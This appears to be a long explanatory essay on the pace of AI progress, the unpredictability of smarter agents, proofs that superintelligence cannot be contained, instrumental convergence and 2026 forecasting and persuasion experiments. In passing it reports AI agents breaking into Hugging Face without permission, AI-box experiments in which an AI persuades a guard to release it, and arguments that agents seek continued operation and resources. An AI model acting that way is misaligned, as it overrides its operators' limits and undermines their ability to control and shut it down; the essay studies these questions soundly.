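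METR's conclusion is almost compatible with what Anthropic had reported weeks earlier. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, although thezvi notes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of twofold. The uncertainty in METR's figures is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2.

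METR disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier period. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

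### Steadier progress across the industry

Progress across the whole industry looks steadier than progress at Anthropic. Epoch AI tested whether progress on four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023 rather than following a single straight line, and found strong evidence that it had on three of them. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

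Most companies adopted reasoning methods from late 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch's general index has risen at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year. A new training method could easily produce this pattern, but a feedback loop that was already strong would make scores rise faster and faster. Progress inside one company could still have accelerated recently without showing in the index, which covers the whole industry and leaves out models that companies keep for internal use.

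Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, also looked at how OpenAI's models perform on tasks from the company's real research. He reads the results as flat in 2026. Flat results would be surprising if automated research were about to take off, but success on a fixed set of tasks is only indirect evidence of how fast a company's research is moving.

### How automation can outrun progress

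AI can take over a large share of the work while progress speeds up only a little. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. AI might then write nearly all of the code, but the researcher's output would rise by only 37 per cent, because the other 70 per cent of the work takes as long as before. If progress depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, and computing power stays the same, progress would speed up by only 17 per cent. Benchmark scores are probably too noisy to show such a small change.

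Anthropic has already run into such limits. Its engineers produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck, and AI has helped its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Anthropic's index may also make automation look more sudden than it is, because a task counts towards the 26 per cent only when Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. If Claude was close to leading many similar tasks in February, a modest improvement could have added all of them to the count by August.

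AI's contribution may also be easy to miss because research gets harder over time. If each advance now takes companies more research effort, AI might be supplying the extra effort while the trend stays the same.

Even the doubling that METR found would not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because it could be a one-off speed-up, like the initial jump in Davidson and Houlden's forecast. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

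METR's report, published two months later, is a reason to take the possibility more seriously. METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its researchers changed their minds about these bottlenecks several times during the study and say they are not confident in their current view.

The pace over the next year or two will be more informative than the doubling itself. If it stays at about twice the old rate while AI takes over much more of the research, the one-off explanation will be more plausible. If it doubles again without a matching increase in chips or staff, that will be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop.

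### Forecasts of the step to superintelligence

Forecasts of how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take are hard to compare because they start from different points. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, the step starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and by the end of that year there is an AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. According to thezvi, METR's findings show that real progress is several months ahead of the scenario. That supports the early part of the scenario more than the nine-month step at the end, which depends on systems nobody has built.

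Surveyed AI researchers have been much more cautious. In a 2016 survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that point. The survey is old, and it leaves out much of the step to superintelligence, because a machine that did every task better than people would already be close to superintelligence on the Google DeepMind scale.

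Other forecasts give a date for AGI but not for superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. An AI could automate AI research long before it met that standard, so the panel's forecast doesn't rule out an early intelligence explosion.

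The estimated time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence depends on which definition of general intelligence is used as the starting point. In July 2026, forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second milestone requires passing harder tests, including a physical one in which the system assembles a model car. Measuring from the first milestone instead of the second would make the interval about four years longer.

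Some recent forecasts concern the automation of AI research, the more relevant starting point for recursive self-improvement. Thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's index and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, but this is a company target rather than a neutral forecast.

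Davidson and Houlden forecast what could happen after full automation. If Greenblatt is right that superintelligence at AI research takes about six years' worth of progress, their figures imply a 20 to 60 per cent chance of reaching it within a year.

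## Why a smarter agent's actions cannot be foreseen in detail

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought people could say very little in advance about what a superintelligence would do. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, when they extrapolated technology carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

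Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vernor Vinge's account of trying to write a story about superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write that story either.

Others thought Vinge went too far. As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recounts in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom replied that some things would remain predictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its creators' values would be a good guide to what it did there. The writer Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures.

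Yudkowsky and others defend a narrower claim, now called Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable than the people watching it, they become less able to predict its exact actions but more confident that it will reach its goal.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by playing the moves they predicted. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. Its programmers understood how it chose a move, but to build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing which moves it would choose.

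Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds two conditions. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, and the person must predict the moves without a machine's help. With a second copy of Deep Blue, a person could predict every move, but could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue. Developers can still use copies to test a system in simulation before they let it act. The simulation is reliable only if the system later receives much the same inputs in the real world.

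The argument rules out only perfect prediction. A player who guesses each of a stronger opponent's moves with 90 per cent accuracy has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of guessing 40 moves in a row. With 50 per cent accuracy, the chance is about one in a trillion. Even with 90 per cent accuracy, the player can lose every game, because the wrongly guessed moves may be the ones that decide it.

The result of a smarter agent's actions is much easier to predict than the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels of skill apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player in any position. But he can still make a testable prediction that Kasparov will win.

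Chess ratings put a number on this kind of prediction. The Elo system estimates a player's expected score from the gap between the two players' ratings, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))*

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player with an 800-point Elo rating advantage should score about 99 points in 100 games. The Elo formula contains no information about the moves, so someone who barely knows the rules can make this forecast as well as an expert. The winner of a longer contest is even easier to predict. If there are no draws, a player with a 200-point advantage has a 76 per cent chance of winning one game, but a 97 per cent chance of winning most of 11 games.

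When the gap in skill is small, the result is hard to predict too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. That score corresponds to a gap of about 60 Elo points, although six games are too few for a good estimate. An AI that has only just surpassed people might be especially hard to forecast, because people could predict neither its exact actions nor whether it would succeed.

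### How a surprising move differs from a random one

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 post that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says the unpredictability of intelligence is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a weak player can do no better than give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. The player then has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The probabilities of individual moves don't reflect that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

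The player should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which opponent makes it. If a slightly better player thinks a move is unlikely because it looks bad, the move probably is bad when RandomBlue makes it, but when Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something the player missed, and the player should expect to do worse than before.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether this was special to intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict where the ball will end up, but the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win.

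A third reader raised a good objection to treating the combination of predictable results and unpredictable actions as a sign of intelligence, which is that a thermostat has it too. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. But this is only because the weather is hard to predict. Anyone who knew the temperature at each moment would know what the thermostat would do, whereas Kasparov's next move is hard to predict even for someone who can see the whole board.

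### When the result can't be predicted either

Forecasting the result of a smarter agent's actions depends on knowing its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted to go somewhere else, the same skill would make arriving at the airport less likely. A mistake about a superintelligence's goal would make a forecast wrong in the same way, so confidence that the superintelligence will succeed is reassuring only if its goals are aligned with those of the people making the forecast.

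Some predictions are possible even when an agent's goal is unknown. Arbital gives the example of people finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means.

The rules must also be fixed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. An agent that could also act outside the game would have many more options. In Yudkowsky's example, it turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the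 internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar but less extreme. The real world has no list of legal moves, which is one reason AI's wider effects on society are even harder to forecast.

Finally, the goal must be achievable. The Elo formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen may well lose to a much weaker opponent. Some goals are impossible for any agent, however intelligent. Yampolskiy cites the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

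But people can be wrong about what is achievable. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone from the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a way to do it, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. A superintelligence that knew facts people don't could likewise succeed in ways people wouldn't recognise even if they saw the plan.

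How much of a plan people could follow would depend partly on the form of superintelligence. Vinge distinguished between speed and quality, much as Bostrom did, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce one human insight. People could eventually follow the reasoning of a mind that was only faster than theirs, but probably not in time to predict what it would do next.

Being surprised by an AI is also weak evidence that it is more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could surprise people by searching options they rarely consider and still be less competent overall.

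### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the chess argument as a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works if "accurately" means predicting every decision in every situation. It does not show how many decisions people would get wrong, or which ones. A person can predict a superintelligence's answer to two plus two without being as intelligent as it is. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions could still be better than random. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe but that people can make it safer.

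The proof also applies to any gap in intelligence, however small, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be much less predictable than an AGI slightly smarter than its developers. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence.

Yudkowsky's chess example suggests that this rule fails when the gap in ability is large. He would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for the weaker Mr. G, so he might find them about equally surprising. Similarly, people might find an expert-level AGI's actions in its strongest fields nearly as hard to predict as a superintelligence's. The two might differ more in what they could achieve.

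### The halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives a different kind of proof. It uses the theory of computation to argue that nobody can reliably determine whether a superintelligence will harm people. A journal published the paper in 2021.

They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues then reason as follows:

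1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if, and only if, the original program stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would cause harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that can always tell whether the superintelligence would cause harm. No such checker can exist, so they conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

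The main objection is that the theorem concerns all possible programs, including ones built specially to defeat the checker, so a particular program may still be possible to check. Developers only have to contain the program they have built, and they can choose a design that is easier to check.

The paper's own example of "busy beavers" supports this objection. These are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best program with five internal states known when the paper appeared ran for 47,176,870 steps, so even a tiny program can be hard to predict without running it. No general method can identify busy beavers, but mathematicians had already found the exact answer for programs with fewer than five states.

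Alfonseca and colleagues reply that methods for proving a program safe work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and respond to the state of the whole world. They are right that nobody has proof methods for such a system. But a laptop can also run any program, and its owner can still know a good deal about what its programs will do. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use their phones with confidence, although nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say the theory of computation can't settle this.

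Their definition of containment is also very demanding. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every action it can't show to be harmless, because such a checker sometimes blocks harmless actions too. That checker might block nearly everything useful, though. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a perfect checker, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well an imperfect one could work.

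The theorem also doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. It applies to spreadsheets, AGIs and superintelligences, so it can't explain why a superintelligence would be harder to predict than an AGI. The chess argument is more relevant to that question, because it depends on one player being better than another.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox disputes another part of the paper, where Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox points out that safety can also depend on how a program computes its answer. Two programs might give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such differences, so Fox thinks it remains an open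 question whether containment is decidable.

Fox still expects the answer to be no, partly because of experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade another person over text chat to release it. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts, which is evidence that people are unreliable guards, but not that a mathematical problem has no solution.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no computable procedure can certify without error or omission that a system is an AGI, and that an AI therefore can't certify this about itself. He calls self-improvement schemes that rely on such certification "ill-posed". But an AI can improve without a perfect certificate, since it can measure whether a new algorithm saves computing power. An AI that builds a more capable successor would still have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

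The large-scale behaviour of a process can sometimes be predicted without running it, even when the details can't. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some cases, a simpler model reproduced the overall pattern even though there was no shortcut for predicting every cell.

### What people can learn from a stronger player

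The best-known example of an unforeseen move by an AI is move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move completely surprised both Lee and the commentators, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). AlphaGo won the match. One famous move does not show how often an AI surprises experts, because people remember it for being surprising.

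Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such ideas afterwards. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, for patterns that corresponded to plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that a second AI could learn from examples. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each idea and turned them into puzzles.

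Four leading grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four ideas in three stages, with four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first chose their own moves, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

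| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's calculations | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 afterwards. Even the first result shows that weaker players can narrow down a stronger player's options, since they found a quarter of the moves in positions chosen for AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

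One of the ideas combined improving a player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop that it planned to move back, because the attack would provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to its final square. The pawn's advance created a weakness that would let White later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster matched AlphaZero on none of the four puzzles for this idea at first, and on two of four afterwards.

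The study is encouraging but small. All four participants improved, but one of them by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. Learning also failed in some cases. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for one idea in the first stage but chose a different move when the same idea came up in the last stage. Schut and colleagues noticed that participants often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar.

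Learning some of AlphaZero's ideas did not make it predictable to the grandmasters, who still chose a different move from it in more than half of the final puzzles. Because Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that a second AI could learn, their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Some of its strength comes from calculating far more positions than a person can, which a grandmaster can't learn from examples.

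## Why the effects on the world are hard to model

A superintelligence's abilities would change the world indirectly, in three steps. They would make new technologies possible, people and AI systems would choose which to build and use, and everyone else would react. Each step is uncertain for a different reason, and an error in predicting an early step carries over into the later ones.

### Predicting what a superintelligence could do

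Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to predict a superintelligence's abilities. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems or use theory to work out what no system could ever do.

Extrapolation has worked well over short ranges. Researchers test several small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the performance of a much larger model in the same family. These curves, called scaling laws, have often been accurate, though they have failed in some settings. A newer method, benchmark stitching, statistically combines results from many tests to compare different models on a single scale. But both methods predict test scores, and nobody knows what score would correspond to curing a disease. A test also stops showing further gains once models get nearly everything right. Genewein and colleagues conclude that extrapolations from today's systems very quickly become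 highly uncertain.

Theory provides limits that apply to any system, however intelligent:

| Source of the limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Sending information faster than light | Very fast computers |
| Logic | A method that can tell whether any program will stop | Checking many particular programs |
| Complexity theory | Exact solutions to some very large problems | Good approximate solutions |
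| Real time | Speeding up experiments that nobody can simulate accurately | Choosing better experiments |
| Imprecise measurement | Exact long-range predictions of some systems | Estimates of what is likely |

Limits on computation may rule out little in practice, as chess shows. Provably perfect play would require searching a vast tree of possible games, which is out of reach even for a very advanced machine. Yet chess programs already play far better than any person by searching only a small part of the tree and estimating the value of the positions they reach. Someone who knew only that perfect play was impossible might have wrongly concluded that computers would be bad at chess.

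To show that an achievement is out of reach, researchers would need to prove that the problem has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues say that theory is currently much less useful for questions about approximation. For many problems, researchers may be able to learn how good an approximation can be only by finding one and running it. Genewein and colleagues therefore think nobody can say today whether a superintelligence could cure every disease or unlock fusion power.

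An imaginary agent called AIXI represents a theoretical upper limit on intelligence. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent does better on average across all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more. But no computer can run AIXI, and its average performance across all computable environments is little help in predicting what a real system could achieve in our world.

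Some limits on prediction matter in practice. If small errors in measuring the weather doubled every day, measuring it a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 20 days. A superintelligence would face the same problem in any system where small errors grow this way, so it might be unable to predict some of its own effects on the world.

### From abilities to technologies

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how much technological progress would follow once AI can do research as well as people. They apply the growth equation used for AI software to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. This makes the returns to research, r, only about 0.3, so progress would not accelerate by itself. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to fit a century of progress into that decade.

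Their conservative scenario easily passes that threshold. It assumes that training runs can't get any larger and that there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold each year. After ten years that effort is about ten million times as large, and technology has advanced as much as it would have in more than 300 years at the old rate.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time, which may limit how much AI can speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compensate by designing much better experiments, reusing existing data and replacing some experiments with simulations. In their model, if physical inputs have a 30 per cent weight in research and don't grow at all, intellectual effort has to grow about 43 per cent faster to sustain the same progress. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

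This conclusion depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers do the easily divided work first and then have to wait for experiments. The two equations give the same result for a small increase in today's research effort. But if effort grows ten-million-fold, the rate of progress rises about 180,000-fold under the original equation and only 13-fold under the alternative, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Historical data can't easily show which equation is right, because research effort has never grown by nearly this much. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that under the alternative, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

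Neither equation predicts which technologies would arrive. A century of progress is an average across fields, and mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while clinical trials slowed medicine. The order in which technologies arrived could matter more than the overall speed. For example, a new vaccine method would have very different effects if it arrived a year before a new biological weapon rather than a year after. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of dangers includes technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

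In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one or can show that none exists. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Experts can also wrongly dismiss a technology as unworkable. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

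### How an economic model represents AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a detailed attempt to connect AI progress to the economy. The model has three parts, which form a loop:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. People, AI and capital produce goods and services, and the economy invests some of the proceeds in more AI.

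Users can change the assumptions, such as how easily AI can replace people or how much computing power full automation requires, and see how economic growth responds.

AI enters these equations as additional labour. The model starts with a fixed set of tasks, and AI takes over more of them and does them more efficiently. Once AI can do all of them, a more capable system can only supply more of the same work. The equations have no term for an ability that no human has. An economist who built such a model in 1900 could have used it to study the effects of machines doing the work of every coachman and clerk, but not to predict antibiotics or air travel.

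GATE also omits productivity growth from research outside AI, so it can't show what would happen if AI discovered a new source of energy. It covers only two extremes for displaced workers, who either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce permanently. Epoch AI acknowledges these simplifications and describes the model as an initial step.

Epoch AI's model also leaves out almost all choices and social reactions. An imaginary benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and tries to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, and users can add uncertainty about how quickly AI will automate work. The model is useful for estimating what a huge supply of human-level work might do to economic output, but it contains no rival companies, elections or wars. A superintelligence could produce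 far more than the model predicts if it could do new things, or far less if a government restricted its use.

### What people and AIs would choose

Forecasters also have to predict who would control the most capable systems and what they would use them for. Nielsen argues that companies, armed forces and open-source developers would disagree about which knowledge is dangerous. He expects that the methods that make one system safe will help others build less restricted ones, and he notes that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars making an existing open model much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. If he is right, predicting what most developers will do is not enough, because one developer who acts differently could have a larger effect than all the others.

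The AI systems might also make choices of their own. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom described one way to forecast these choices, called instrumental convergence. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of the argument, an agent would seek energy and hardware so that it doesn't run short, faster software so that it is less likely to fail, and continued operation because it can't finish a task after someone shuts it down.

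Even when an agent's goal is chosen at random, some choices can be more likely than others. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of three. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door 75 per cent of the time, so it will usually choose the door that keeps more options open.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine this kind of reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that agents with randomly selected desires would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires or give them more choices later. But he found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

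An agent with random desires doesn't automatically try to preserve itself. The world could develop in many different ways after the agent is shut down, so shutdown isn't a single outcome. The agent might care about any of these futures, and it might prefer some of them to anything it could achieve by staying on.

However, companies train AI systems to complete long tasks rather than giving them random goals. For most of these tasks, it helps a system to keep running and to have more computing power. Gallow's result is therefore a stronger objection to claims about all possible goals than to claims about the goals companies are likely to choose.

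Design could also weaken these tendencies. Genewein and colleagues discuss systems that aim only for immediate results and systems that accept correction, but they note that most of this work is still theoretical. Even a system that only answers questions could have an incentive to steer people towards questions with predictable answers. Developers can use instrumental convergence to identify which tendencies to look for, but not to predict how strong a tendency will be or what an AI will do because of it.

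### Whether intelligence brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but remained tools. They think an AI system's power depends on its capability and also on institutions, incentives and rules, which determine who uses AI and for what. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, locates the disagreement in this step from capability to power.

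They also doubt that AI can be much better than people at some of the tasks that matter most for power. Extra intelligence can't greatly improve forecasts of outcomes that depend largely on chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

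### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasting improved faster in 2026 than many people expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

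These results come close to contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but they don't refute it. They show parity rather than a clear lead, and the Cup covered many kinds of events, not just geopolitics. It also didn't pit AI directly against a team of trained people with tools. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests, although its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor particularly expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as revolutions. A single season of questions is unlikely to include enough of these for a fair test.

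In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This suggests that skill can make a large difference to forecasting and that most people are well below the limit, but it doesn't show how much further a superintelligence could go.

AI forecasters may be less help in predicting the effects of superintelligence, partly because this requires conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to employment if a company built such a system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them worse than the best superforecasters. Developers also improve their forecasting systems by testing them on past events, using only the information available beforehand,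 but they can't do this for superintelligence because none has existed yet.

### Persuasion experiments in 2026

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

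| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

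The debaters were well placed to succeed. They had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, they chose the issues, and they could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality, so it gives little indication of what a system that understood people much more deeply could do.

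In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but here they had to persuade people by text.

These experiments do not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Agreeing with a policy is not an action, and most people would not consider giving a few pence to charity to be against their own interests. A closer test would compare AI with professional swindlers at getting people to hand over their savings, but researchers could not ethically run it. The experiments do show that AI can persuade people better than experts can, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny.

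The results also support part of their argument about power. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers, and their original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone trying to change an election would have to get millions of people to talk to the AI, probably more than once. That requires access to people's attention, which persuasive skill alone doesn't provide.

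Institutions don't always control access, however. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, since those people can share in its advantages. That is a good argument as long as people improve on what the AI does alone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that top human forecasters already use AI, but that how much human supervision the AI still needs is now an open question. If people stop adding anything, giving them the same tools will no longer help them keep up.

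### What forecasters can still say

Some effects are easier to forecast because they don't require superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold each year. If this continues, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few organisations can now afford would become widely available, even if the best systems stopped improving. This fall in cost gives a rough lower bound on how much AI could change the world, provided the trend holds and people are free to use the systems they can afford.

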